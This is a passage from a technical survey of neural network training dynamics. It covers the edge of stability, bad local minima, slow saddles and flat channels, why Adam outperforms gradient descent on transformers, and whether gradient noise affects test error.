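y(t+1) = y(t) + h(α − ½βx²).

Here α measures how strongly ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of ∇S. While x is small, y rises steadily. Once y is positive, the swings grow. When x² exceeds 2α/β, the sharpness starts to fall, and when it drops below 2/h, the swings shrink and the cycle begins again. The equations have the same form as a classic predator-prey model, in which the populations rise and fall in turn. In the two-weight run above, nothing pushed the sharpness back up, so there was only one burst of swings.

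The resulting path is close to one that lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/h. Damian and colleagues proved that gradient descent follows this constrained path for a limited number of steps. Their proof assumes that progressive sharpening occurs, which they do not explain, and that only one eigenvalue exceeds the limit. It also assumes bounds on higher derivatives. These bounds failed in some of their experiments, especially with logistic loss, which required a more general version of the equations. Their tests used small networks, including a three-layer convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images.

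In practice several eigenvalues usually reach the limit, and the swings then interact chaotically. In their 2024 paper on central flows, Cohen and colleagues avoid tracking each swing and describe only the average path. With one eigenvalue at the limit, this path, the central flow, obeys

dw/dt = −h [∇L + ½σ²∇S],

where σ² is the average squared size of the swings. Only one value of σ² keeps the sharpness exactly at 2/h, and they use that value. This amounts to removing from the loss gradient the part that would raise the sharpness. When no eigenvalue is at the limit, the central flow is simply gradient flow.

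They tested this on a small vision transformer, a network that treats an image as a sequence of patches. Its sharpness reached the limit around step 2,900, and a second eigenvalue reached it around step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the actual weights throughout, whereas gradient flow drifted steadily away. The loss falls smoothly along the central flow, and the measured loss rises and falls because the weights swing around that flow. The derivation is informal, and the evidence comes from small networks and datasets because computing the central flow takes a lot of computation. The central flow is also less accurate at large step sizes and with ReLU units.

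*Edge Flow* (2026) gives a continuous-time model that reproduces the individual loss spikes, which the central flow averages out.

*A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Gan, 2026) proves convergence for losses whose solutions form a continuous set. Near such a set, the weights can settle into a stable two-step oscillation across the valley while they drift along it towards lower sharpness. The theorem applies when descent starts close to a solution whose sharpness is exactly 2/h, where h is the step size, provided that the oscillation is stable and the sharpness varies along the valley at that point. It therefore explains how descent settles at the end of training, but not how it got near a solution. Gan also notes that the cause of progressive sharpening is unresolved.

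Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, addresses why training reaches the limit at all. If d is the change in the weights in one step and c is a weighted average of the curvature along that step, the loss changes by exactly

−(‖d‖²/2h)(2 − hc).

The changes in loss at each step add up to the total change, and the loss can't fall by more than the gap between its starting value and its lowest possible value. If the weights keep moving, so that the sum of the ‖d‖² grows without bound, and the loss stays bounded, then the average of c, weighted by ‖d‖², has to approach 2/h. The argument assumes nothing about the network except that its loss is smooth and has a lower bound. But it puts little constraint on a run that converges after moving only a short way. Also, c is the curvature in the direction of travel, which can be well below the sharpness.

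The 2/h rule also applies only to plain gradient descent. With the common form of momentum, the limit becomes (2 + 2β)/h, where β is now the momentum factor, so a factor of 0.9 almost doubles it. *The Road Taken* (2026) compares several full-batch optimisers on CIFAR-10 and finds that they often level off away from the predicted threshold. For AdaGrad, which adapts the step size of each weight, the measured edge was 1.42 times the prediction at a step size of 0.01 and 21 times at 0.1.

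### Large steps can hide traps or create them

Stability depends only on curvature, so gradient descent with a finite step size leaves minima that are too sharp, whatever their loss. Someone who trained with large steps could therefore miss many sharp, bad local minima. The low training losses of Geiping and colleagues, and the 329-step run in the table, show that full-batch gradient descent did not get stuck at those step sizes. They don't show whether there were no bad minima near the path or only ones too sharp for gradient descent to settle in.

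This weakens full-batch training as a test of the noise explanation, because the instability of large steps can also shake the weights out of poor minima, with no randomness involved. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, argue that mini-batch noise and this instability work through the same term. Gradient noise adds to the swings along the most sharply curved direction, and larger swings push the sharpness down further. They predict that SGD levels off at a sharpness of about

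2/h − hβσ²/(4α),

with α and β as in the equations of Damian and colleagues and σ² now the variance of the gradient noise in that direction. With a full batch, σ² is zero and the limit is 2/h again. Their measurements on CIFAR-10 agreed with the formula, which explains why smaller batches lead to flatter solutions. Removing the noise therefore raises the sharpness at which the weights can stay, but does not stop the shaking.

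Larger steps do not always favour good minima, either. In Sun and colleagues' example, with loss (1 + a(b − 1)²/8)², the bad local minima at (a, 1) have sharpness a/2, while every exact fit has sharpness of at least 2.38. At h = 1 the sharpness limit is 2, so every exact fit is unstable, but the bad minima with a between 0 and 4 are stable.

Large steps can stop gradient descent from reaching a solution even when the landscape has no bad minima. The flattest solution of the two-weight loss is (1, 1), with sharpness 4, so no solution is stable above h = 0.5. At h = 0.6, runs that start near (0.9, 0.9) end in a cycle between about (1.14, 1.14) and (0.73, 0.73), and the loss alternates between 0.09 and 0.22 forever. The central flow predicts the average of this cycle well. It stops at about (0.94, 0.94), where the sharpness is exactly 2/h and lowering the loss further would raise the sharpness,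 and the cycle's average is also about 0.94 in each weight.

### Gradient flow as a control

To test whether training needs either noise or instability, one has to remove both. Cohen and colleagues did this by approximating gradient flow with the Runge–Kutta method, which combines several gradient evaluations into each step and follows the continuous path much more closely than gradient descent does. To keep the method stable, they also shortened the step as the sharpness rose.

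On 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, they report 21 combinations of network and loss that reached 99% training accuracy this way. The networks are small, with about 657,000 weights in the fully connected ones and 31,000 in the convolutional ones. The convolutional networks have about six weights per image but fewer weights than the 50,000 outputs they produce on the training set, so they are overparameterised only relative to the number of images.

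In 12 of the 21 cases, the network contains ReLU units, max-pooling or another component with kinks, so gradient flow is not guaranteed to follow a unique path. Those runs are best understood as gradient descent with very small steps, which is enough here because such steps are stable.

The researchers also used gradient flow for 60 runs at six widths and 40 runs at four depths, again on 5,000 images, to study how the sharpness grows. They found that it rises more in narrower and deeper networks and with more training data. Higher sharpness requires shorter steps, so gradient flow takes the most computation on the networks and datasets that people use in practice, which is why there are so few large runs.

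On the full training set, only the VGG with batch normalisation reached 99%. That run is the best single piece of evidence that a standard convolutional network can fit CIFAR-10 from a random start without help from noise or instability. The researchers stopped the other VGG at 37.1% and the ResNet at 43.2% because finishing would have taken too much computation. Neither run had visibly failed, but we don't know whether gradient flow would eventually fit all 50,000 images with either network.

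## When does full-batch gradient descent fail to reach low training error?

A full-batch run that ends with a high training loss may have reached a bad local minimum, or it may only be converging slowly. Both kinds of failure occur, and more steps help only when the run is slow.

### Too few weights

The simplest cause of failure is a network that is too small. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2018), in *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, measured how small that is for fully connected ReLU networks. The inputs were random points on a sphere, each with a random label of 1 or −1, so the network had to memorise every label. The loss for an example with label y and output f was

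½ max(0, ½ − yf)².

Unlike cross-entropy, this loss is exactly zero once yf reaches ½, so training can finish.

Geiger and colleagues trained networks of about 8,000 weights for ten million steps of full-batch Adam. Below 2.8 examples per weight, the networks fitted every training example. Above 2.9, they left about 0.75 examples per weight unfitted, roughly a quarter of the training set. The switch therefore came at about 0.35 weights per example. Geiger and colleagues named it after the jamming of grains, which flow freely until they are packed too densely and then lock into a solid.

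The switch is sharp. In a companion paper, Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018), in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, report 128 runs close to it. In 37 of them every example was fitted, and in 74 there were more than 0.4 unfitted examples per weight. They list only 19 runs in between and blame most of those on rounding errors. (The counts add up to 130, so one of them must be a slip.)

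Mini-batch noise made little difference. SGD with cross-entropy gave a similar switch, which shifted only slightly with the optimiser and batch size. Training length mattered more. In short runs on large datasets, some examples always remained misclassified, whatever the size of the network.

Geiger and colleagues explain the switch with the Hessian, which has the same two terms as for the squared loss. The rank of the Jacobian term is now at most the number of unfitted examples, and in these networks about half of the eigenvalues of the error term are negative. At a minimum of a smooth loss, the Jacobian term has to cancel all of this negative curvature, which takes at least one unfitted example for every two weights. A network with more than two weights per example cannot have that many, so it cannot get stuck at such a minimum. In ReLU networks, kinks in the loss can hold the weights in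 place along up to a quarter of the directions. The Jacobian term may then have to cancel negative curvature in only another quarter, which raises the limit to four weights per example.

The argument assumes without proof that a fixed share of those eigenvalues is negative. Geiger and colleagues support this assumption with measurements in trained networks and an informal calculation for random data. The limit is also about eleven times the measured switch point.

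ReLU networks of every width have bad minima in which the network acts linearly on the data. These do not contradict the argument, which depends on the effective number of weights, meaning those that independently affect the function near the training data. In the three-unit example from the section on bad minima, that number is two, fewer than the three training examples. Geiger and colleagues say that a very poor initialisation can put a network in such a state, and that the effective number then drops to one if the output is constant.

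Networks need fewer weights to fit real labels than random ones. Geiger and colleagues reduced each MNIST image to ten numbers and trained networks to tell odd digits from even ones. A network with about 3,900 weights stopped being able to fit its training set somewhere between 31,000 and 68,000 images, which is 8 to 17 images per weight.

In *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) trained each network on larger and larger sets of examples until it could no longer classify all of them correctly, even after three more attempts. Networks often fitted far fewer examples than they had weights, especially when the labels were random. Geiger and colleagues' networks fitted many more examples per weight, possibly because they trained for millions of steps, but the architectures and data also differed.

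Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues also found the most direct evidence that full-batch training can fit fewer examples than SGD. They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 and tuned the step size for each method. SGD fitted more images than full-batch gradient descent when the labels were correct, but not when they were random.

They counted a run only if its gradient was small, its loss was stable and its Hessian had no negative eigenvalues. If these checks are reliable, some full-batch runs ended in bad local minima, even though the same network could fit datasets of that size with SGD. But very slow descent can also pass such checks, as the channels described below show. The result concerns networks close to the limit of what they can fit, so it is weak evidence about networks far from that limit, such as Geiping and colleagues' ResNet-18.

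### Starting weights and datasets that trap training

Full-batch gradient descent can fail from a bad initialisation, however large the network. For example, very negative initial biases can make a whole layer of ReLU units output zero for every training example, and even mini-batch noise cannot reactivate them. Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016) prove in *Local minima in training of neural networks* that such an initialisation exists for every finite regression dataset.

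Random initialisation rarely turns off a whole ReLU layer for every input unless the network is narrow and deep. If the weights are symmetric around zero and there are no biases, each unit is off for a given input with probability ½, so a whole layer of m units is off with probability 2⁻ᵐ. In a network with ten hidden layers, at least one layer is off for that input in 94% of random starts if the layers have two units, in 1% if they have ten, and almost never if they have a hundred. The chance that a layer is off for every input at once is lower still.

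Training can also get stuck while the network's units are active. One of Świrszcz and colleagues' datasets has three points on the left, at inputs −1, 0 and 1, and three on the right, at 10, 11 and 12. The network has three ReLU units and ten weights. In the better of two local minima, two units fit the left-hand points and one fits the right-hand points, and the squared errors add up to 1/6. In the worse one, one unit fits the left-hand points and two fit the right-hand points, and the errors add up to 2/3. Moving a unit from right to left would allow a better fit, but every small step in that direction raises the loss.

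The simplest test has four points in the plane. The points (1, 0) and (0.2, 0.6) belong to one class, and (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.2) to the other. The line segment joining the first pair crosses the segment joining the second, so no straight line can separate the classes. The table shows how often the two full-batch methods succeeded in training a network with one hidden layer from random weights.

| Hidden units | Weights | Gradient descent, ReLU | Adam, ReLU | Gradient descent, sigmoid | Adam, sigmoid |
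|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 16% | 7% | 62% | 0% |
| 3 | 13 | 33% | 34% | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 17 | 66% | 50% | 100% | 2% |
| 5 | 21 | 68% | 51% | 100% | 27% |
| 6 | 25 | 69% | 61% | 100% | 17% |
| 7 | 29 | 86% | 69% | 100% | 58% |

Gradient descent failed in 14% of runs with seven ReLU units, even though the network had about seven weights per example. The failed networks were almost linear around the four points, probably because most of the points lay in a region where no unit switched between active and inactive. Świrszcz and colleagues also report that SGD can solve the task with only two hidden units, but they do not say how often it does.

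Bad local minima were harder to construct for sigmoid networks. Świrszcz and colleagues failed several times to build a dataset that produced one for two sigmoid units. They then ran gradient descent on the data instead of the weights, moving the points until the gradient at a fixed setting of the weights vanished. On the resulting ten points, the network has a local minimum where it classifies only four correctly, while another setting of the weights classifies eight correctly. All the Hessian eigenvalues at the minimum are positive. But the network has nine weights for ten examples, so it is not overparameterised.

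### Targets that gradient descent learns too slowly

The parity of a set of bits is whether it contains an odd or even number of ones. Suppose the target is the parity of an unknown subset of n input bits. A network of modest size can compute any such parity. But as Furman and colleagues explain, a theorem by Kearns implies that gradient descent cannot learn the whole class in a number of steps polynomial in n.

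Gradient descent can fail to learn a parity because the gradient contains almost no information about which parity is the target. If the labels are 1 and −1, the target affects the gradient of the squared loss only through the average, over all inputs, of the label times the derivative of the output. There are 2ⁿ possible parities of n bits, and any two are uncorrelated, so the squares of the derivative's correlations with all of them add up to at most its mean square. A typical correlation is therefore at most 2^(−n/2) times the size of the derivative, a factor of 0.00003 for 30 bits and about 10⁻¹⁵ for 100 bits. Double-precision arithmetic rounds numbers at about 10⁻¹⁶ of their size, so at 100 bits the signal is almost lost in rounding.

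This does not show that overparameterised networks fail to fit their training data, because the averages run over all 2ⁿ inputs. For 30 bits that is more than a billion inputs, far more than the number of weights in a network of modest size. On a small sample of inputs, a wide enough network can memorise parity labels like any others, as the convergence theorems guarantee. Parity matters here because it shows that an explanation of why training succeeds must be incomplete if it applies to every target the network can represent.

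Furman and colleagues use parity to test whether a landscape without bad minima explains gradient descent's success. They study tree tensor networks, in which each node of a tree combines the signals from its branches by a function that is linear in each signal separately. Such nodes can multiply signals, so a small tree can compute parity. For every target that the network can represent, they prove that a local minimum is global if it has minimum norm, meaning that the network's rescaling symmetries cannot make its weights smaller. They also prove that there are no bad valleys, even without this condition. The proof checker Lean has verified the main theorems.

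Parity remains hard for gradient descent because of saddles. With n inputs, there is a half-learned solution that is a saddle of order at least n/2, so moving a small distance t away from it lowers the loss by at most about t^(n/2). The loss (abc − 1)² is a simpler example, with a saddle at the origin that has no downward curvature. Multiplying more weights together makes the loss around the origin even flatter.

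Flatter saddles take much longer to escape. Suppose that the loss falls as −xᵏ in the escape direction and gradient flow starts at x = 0.1. Reaching x = 1 takes about 1.2 units of time for an ordinary strict saddle (k = 2), 12 units for k = 4, 1.25 million for k = 10 (the lower limit for parity on 20 inputs), and about 3 × 10¹⁵ for k = 20. Training can therefore be slow even when there are no bad minima. Furman and colleagues conjecture that other hard targets create similar saddles.

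In theory, SGD can do better than full-batch gradient descent on such targets. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that SGD with one example per step can learn any function that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, whereas full-batch gradient descent and SGD with large batches cannot. The gradient from a single example depends strongly on that example's label, and averaging over many examples cancels this information. SGD's advantage here therefore does not come from escaping a minimum. The theorem relies on a network and starting weights built for the purpose, so it does not imply that SGD learns parity from an ordinary random start.

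### Slow descent that looks like a minimum

*Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues, 2025) describes channels where the loss falls slowly, which makes them easy to mistake for minima. Along a channel, the incoming weights of two hidden units become more and more alike, while their outgoing weights grow without limit in opposite directions. The units' large contributions nearly cancel, and the small difference between them is useful to the network.

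For example, take units with the smooth nonlinearity s(z) = log(1 + eᶻ), called softplus, and outgoing weights 5 and −5. The function

5 s(1.1x) − 5 s(0.9x)

is 0.7309 at x = 1. As the incoming weights approach 1 and the outgoing weights grow to match, the function approaches x times the slope of s at x, which is 0.7311 at x = 1. Two units can get as close to this new function as one likes, but they reach it only with infinite weights.

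Gradient flow moves extremely slowly along a channel. The gap between the two incoming weights shrinks in proportion to 1/A, where A is the size of the outgoing weights. The remaining excess loss is generally proportional to the square of this gap, and therefore to 1/A², so gradient flow increases A at a rate proportional to 1/A³. Reaching a value of A ten times larger takes about 10,000 times as long and reduces the excess loss by a factor of 100.

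Martinelli and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on regression tasks, using solvers that follow gradient flow closely. On every dataset, a substantial share of runs from ordinary random starts ended in channels, and the share was larger when the target function was rougher. The final losses were similar to those at finite minima, so ending in a channel is not necessarily worse.

They also found that 10% to 30% of runs in networks without biases stopped on a plateau where two units had identical incoming weights, so the network computed only what a smaller one could. Adding biases removed almost all of these plateaus.

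A flat loss curve can come from a bad minimum, a saddle, a channel or a step size that is too large. Of the measurements that help tell these apart, the gradient norm takes the least compute. Under gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared gradient norm. If the squared norm is 10⁻⁶, another 1,000 units of time will lower the loss by only about 0.001, unless the gradient grows. A large gradient with a flat loss suggests that the weights are swinging across a valley, in which case a smaller step size should lower the loss. A small gradient does not distinguish a minimum from a saddle.

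When training stalls, the smallest Hessian eigenvalue often shows whether the weights are near a saddle or a local minimum. If it is clearly negative, the weights are near a saddle or on a slope that curves downward, and its size indicates how long gradient descent will take to escape. At a saddle where this eigenvalue is −2, a step size of 0.1 makes a displacement along the corresponding direction grow by 20% per step, or tenfold in 13 steps. With an eigenvalue of −0.001, growing tenfold takes about 23,000 steps. If the gradient is almost zero and all eigenvalues are clearly positive, there is a minimum nearby, as in Safran and Shamir's computer-verified cases.

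The Hessian can have a zero eigenvalue at either a saddle or a bad local minimum. The origin of (abc − 1)² is a saddle with only zero eigenvalues, and the bad minimum in Sun and colleagues' example also has a zero eigenvalue. In ReLU networks, kinks can also hold the weights in place along directions in which the Hessian is negative. In Geiger and colleagues' ReLU networks, about 10% of the eigenvalues were negative at the end of training.

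The remaining test is to train for longer, which can take a very long time. Geiger and colleagues trained a smooth network of 2,232 weights on 11,000 random examples, too many for it to fit. After ten million steps, the Hessian of the loss still had 11 negative eigenvalues, the lowest at −0.00005. After 100 million steps it had six, the lowest at −0.000004. The run was evidently approaching a minimum but had not reached one.

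Detecting a channel requires looking at the weights. Martinelli and colleagues searched for pairs of units with nearly parallel incoming weights and large outgoing weights, then checked that almost all of the remaining movement was in those weights. The sharpness (the largest Hessian eigenvalue) keeps growing in a channel, so gradient descent with step size h should stop advancing once the sharpness reaches 2/h. The run would then look even more like one that has converged.

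### Transformers and rare classes

Plain gradient descent's best-known practical failure is on transformers, the networks behind language models. Practitioners train them with Adam because SGD does much worse. One explanation was that language data produce gradient noise with occasional extreme errors, which Adam tolerates better. *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap* (Kunstner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this explanation by removing the noise.

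In experiments on three language tasks, with the step size tuned separately for each method and batch size, full-batch gradient descent still lagged far behind Adam, and the gap grew with batch size. SGD's loss curves were similar at most batch sizes, so it was neither held back by noise nor dependent on it. Sign descent, which is much simpler than Adam, closed most of the full-batch gap. It uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so every weight moves by the same amount. Turning off dropout, which randomly disables units during training, did not change the pattern.

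The full-batch runs were short, as the table shows, because each step uses the whole dataset.

| Task | Training examples | Full-batch steps | Steps with the smallest batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, small transformer | 26,520 | 3,200 | 165,900 |
| WikiText-2, Transformer-XL | 16,240 | 320 | 32,600 |
| SQuAD question answering, DistilBERT | 87,680 | 60 | 13,705 |

On WikiText-2, the 320 full-batch steps took 8 to 10 hours, so a hundred times as many would have taken more than a month. Kunstner and colleagues acknowledge that they may have seen only the beginning of training, and that changing the step size over time might have helped gradient descent. Their runs show that gradient descent is slow on these tasks, but not that it would stall at a high loss if training continued. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, plain SGD benefited from larger batches as much as Adam did.

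*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of gradient descent's slowness to rare words. A language model treats every word or word fragment as a class. A few classes are very common, but the many rare ones together make up a large part of the text.

They illustrate the problem with a weighted sum of simple losses, ½πw² for each class, where π is the class's frequency. Each step of gradient descent with step size h multiplies w by 1 − hπ. If one class has a frequency of 10% and another 0.01%, then with h = 10 the common class reaches its minimum in one step, but the rare class's w shrinks by only 0.1% per step and needs about 4,600 steps to fall to 1% of its starting value. A step size above 20 would make the common class diverge. Sign descent avoids the problem because the frequency does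 not affect the size of its steps.

A convolutional network trained with full-batch gradient descent can also fail to fit rare classes. Kunstner and colleagues kept the ten MNIST classes, with about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 new classes of five images each. They made the new images by copying existing ones and adding a small barcode in a corner. On the original MNIST, gradient descent and Adam both drove the loss to zero. On the enlarged dataset, gradient descent made almost no progress on the new images, about half the total, while Adam made progress on both the new and the original images. The balanced classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10 may therefore partly explain why full-batch gradient descent looks so reliable on them.

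Rare classes do not fully explain the gap between Adam and SGD. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, compared the two on text, images, molecules and DNA, tuning the step size and momentum for both. On human DNA, which has only five symbols to predict, most of them about equally common, SGD still ended with a loss about 11% higher than Adam's. On a version of ImageNet with many rare classes, Adam's advantage nearly disappeared after they modernised the network and clipped the gradients.

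The architecture also mattered. ResNet-50 reached a 13% lower loss with SGD than with Adam after one pass through ImageNet-21K, a larger image collection. Zhang and colleagues then replaced its batch normalisation, ReLU units and ordinary convolutions, one after another, with the kinds that modern designs use. After all three changes, SGD's loss was about 12% higher than Adam's.

The most consistent pattern was that SGD did better with small batches and Adam with large ones, with a crossover that depended on the data and the network. On the DNA data, however, Adam was ahead even with one example per step, and on ResNet-50 SGD was still ahead at a batch size of 65,536. Full-batch training uses the largest possible batch, so plain gradient descent should usually compare worst with Adam there.

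### When training never aims at an exact fit

Most of the evidence on bad minima is for networks that could fit their training sets exactly. Large language models usually cannot, because they train on many more words than they have weights and process most of the text only once. Zhang and colleagues compared the two cases using a transformer with 50 million weights and batches of 1,024.

In one experiment, a model with five weights for every token in its training data made 80 passes over 10 million tokens (words or word fragments) of simple stories. Training began with Adam at a constant step size, then switched to either Adam or SGD with a step size that shrank to zero. Both optimisers brought the loss close to zero, though SGD was slower.

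In the other experiment, the model made a single pass over a billion tokens of web text, or 20 tokens per weight. The runs that switched to SGD only roughly matched Adam at a constant step size, while those that continued with Adam and a shrinking step size reached a clearly lower loss. Training the same model on this text with a single optimiser from the start gave a final loss of 3.683 with Adam and 3.995 with SGD, which correspond to typical probabilities of 2.5% and 1.8% for the correct token.

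Neither loss is close to zero, but this does not mean that training got stuck. The same text can continue in many ways, so even a perfect model of the language would have a positive loss on new text, and in a single pass almost every batch is new to the model. Nobody knows the lowest achievable loss for such a model, so researchers can compare optimisers with one another but cannot tell how far above the minimum a run ended.

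## Does success without gradient noise say anything about test error?

Full-batch gradient descent can fit the training images of CIFAR-10, so gradient noise is not needed to reach low training error in the image networks described so far. The exception is near the limit of what a network can fit, where Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that SGD fitted more images. Solutions with the same training error differ on new data, so noise could still affect test error by influencing which solution training reaches, though whether noise has this influence is less clear.

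### Perfect fits of very different quality

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, used SGD with the usual step sizes to train standard networks on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. A small version of Inception, a convolutional network with 1.6 million weights (about three for each output on the training set), fitted every random label. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, no better than guessing. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 85.75%.

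Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. On ImageNet, a larger Inception reached 95.20% training accuracy on more than a million random labels from a thousand classes. The researchers also proved that a network with one hidden ReLU layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10, that is 103,072 weights.

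*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why a restriction to simple functions can't be the reason that networks do well on true labels. If training could reach only simple functions, it would leave a high training error on random labels, and it does not.

However, random labels do not show that two solutions to the *same* problem can differ in test error, because no network can predict random labels better than by guessing. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) tested whether they can in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*. They copied each training image several times, set a random part of the pixels in each copy to zero and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network to fit this set, then continued training from those weights on the original images with the true labels.

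ResNet-18 reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels from both this start and an ordinary random one. Its test accuracy, averaged over five runs, was 56.0% from the bad start and 84.8% from the random one. In the second stage of training, SGD moved the weights from the bad start by only about 0.2 times their final norm, compared with 0.95 from a random start.

These runs used batches of 128, so mini-batch noise was present. If such noise favours good solutions, the effect was too weak to overcome a bad start in 350 epochs. Changing the training recipe helped much more. With augmentation and weight decay together, runs from the two starts reached 94.2% and 94.7% test accuracy. Momentum alone brought both to about 89%, although it adds no information about the images and no penalty on the weights.

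Liu and colleagues did not try full-batch training from the bad start. Poggio and colleagues did find a smaller difference in test performance without mini-batch noise. In their runs, repeated perturbation raised the test loss, while the training loss kept returning to its old level.

### Noise and flat solutions

The best-known argument for gradient noise is that it steers training towards flat solutions, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. The weights of a flat solution can be written with fewer digits, so it is simpler in that sense, and simpler solutions should do better on new data.

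In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained six networks with Adam, using batches of either 256 examples or 10% of the training set. They trained until the loss stopped improving, and training accuracy averaged above 98% in every case. All six networks had lower test accuracy with the large batches, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points.

They also measured how far the loss could rise within a small box around each solution. This sensitivity score was 9 to 220 times higher for the large-batch solutions, though the loss rose steeply in only about 5% of the directions. They argued that noise pushes the weights out of sharp basins, and that large batches have too little noise to do so.

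*Train longer, generalize better* (2017) attributes the gap in test error between large-batch and small-batch training to large batches taking fewer steps in the same number of epochs. According to the summary of this argument in the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), the gap disappears when the number of updates is adjusted. Geiping and colleagues' full-batch accuracy of 95.68%, against 95.70% for SGD, is consistent with this, although they needed a gradient penalty as well as more steps.

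Noise can still select better solutions, and this has been proved in a simple model. Li and colleagues study label noise, which randomly perturbs the training labels at every step and so persists even when the model fits the data exactly. Near a surface of solutions, this noise pushes the weights back and forth across the loss valley, which makes them drift towards its wider parts, as the oscillations at the edge of stability do.

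With label noise, the drift lowers the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues. For the two-weight loss (ab − 1)², the trace on the solution curve ab = 1 is 2(a² + b²), so the noise slowly moves the weights from (4, 1/4) towards (1, 1).

Li and colleagues study a regression problem in which only κ of the d inputs matter. With label noise, training needs on the order of κ ln d examples to learn the target, however large the starting weights. Noise-free gradient descent needs on the order of d examples if it starts in the lazy regime. With 10 relevant inputs out of 10,000, this is roughly 90 examples against 10,000, ignoring constants. But Li and colleagues also cite earlier proofs that noise-free descent favours sparse solutions when the starting weights are small, so in this problem label noise compensates for starting weights that are too large.

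Ordinary mini-batch noise is harder to analyse. Many theories assume that its variance is proportional to the curvature of the loss. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) point out in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* that this cannot hold in general, because doubling the loss doubles the curvature but quadruples the variance. In the fully connected layers they measured, the variance grew roughly in proportion to curvature for squared error and faster for cross-entropy, with an exponent of at most 2. At an exponent of 1.5, a direction with 100 times the curvature gets 1,000 times the noise variance. This noise is strongest in the steepest directions, which fits the idea that it favours flat regions, but the measurements do not connect it to test error.

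The optimiser affects flatness even when the batch size stays the same. Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024), in *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD*, compared SGD with natural gradient descent, which rescales each step to even out the curvature and so moves further in flat directions. They measured how the volume of the low-loss region around a solution grows with the allowed loss ε. If it grows as ε^λ, a lower λ means a more degenerate solution. A quadratic bowl with k curved directions has λ = k/2, and flat directions add nothing to λ.

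On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, natural gradient descent ended at solutions with a higher λ and a higher Hessian trace. The theory that links λ to test error concerns an average over many possible weight settings, so it does not directly predict the test error of any one of these networks.

### Flatness changes when the weights are rescaled

Sharpness alone cannot determine test error. Dinh and colleagues showed that rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the network's predictions.

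Keskar and colleagues' score partly avoids this problem because their box is larger for larger weights. But in the two-weight network, the score is still about nine times higher at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1), although both settings give the same function. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) notes that rescaling individual units can also change such measures, and calls the general problem unsolved.

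As Zhang, Liao and colleagues point out, the objection does not conflict with the claim that flat minima generalise well. Rescaling cannot make a solution arbitrarily flat. In the two-weight problem, if the target product is c instead of 1, the solutions satisfy ab = c and the flattest have sharpness 4|c|. Gradient descent with step size h can settle only where the sharpness is below 2/h, so it can settle at a solution only if |c| is below 1/(2h), which is 5 at h = 0.1.

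In this example, the step size therefore restricts both the function that training can learn and the weights that represent it. Whether that lowers test error depends on the data. Limiting steep functions helps if a large c is a recording error, but if the true answer is 8, training with h = 0.1 cannot settle on it.

### A penalty that comes from finite steps

Gradient descent also has a preference that needs neither noise nor instability. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, derived it by comparing one step with gradient flow. Over a time h, gradient flow moves the weights by approximately

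−h∇L + ½h²H∇L,

where H is the Hessian. The second term appears because the gradient changes along the way. A single step of gradient descent moves them by −h∇L only. To reproduce that step, a continuous path needs an extra push of −½hH∇L, and H∇L is half the gradient of ‖∇L‖². Gradient descent therefore stays closer to gradient flow on the modified loss

L + (h/4)‖∇L‖²

than to gradient flow on L itself.

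For the two-weight loss, the modified loss is L(1 + h(a² + b²)), which favours small weights and therefore flatter solutions. Starting from (1.5, 0), gradient flow ends at about (1.62, 0.62), with sharpness 6.0. Gradient descent with h = 0.2 ends at about (1.52, 0.66), with sharpness 5.5. The stability limit at this step size is 10, so the difference does not come from instability.

Barrett and Dherin found that larger steps led to smaller gradients and higher test accuracy in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. To check that the gradient penalty itself could raise test accuracy, they added a stronger version of it to the loss of a ResNet, and its test accuracy rose.

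They also state that the effect does not help gradient descent escape local minima. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the penalty is zero there, and every local minimum of L is also a local minimum of the modified loss. The penalty can change which solution training reaches, but it can't explain why training avoids bad minima.

The formula is reliable only for small steps. On a one-weight loss with curvature λ, gradient descent with hλ = 0.2 multiplies the weight by 0.8 at each step, and the modified loss predicts 0.803. At hλ = 1.8, the true factor is −0.8 but the predicted factor is 0.03. Full-batch training often ends up near hλ = 2 in its most sharply curved direction, so the formula is mainly useful for the earlier part of training.

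Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the analysis to mini-batches and arrived at the penalty on each batch's gradient that Geiping and colleagues added to their full-batch runs. If an epoch has m batches and Lᵢ is the loss on batch i, this penalty equals the full-batch one plus

(h/4m) Σ ‖∇Lᵢ − ∇L‖².

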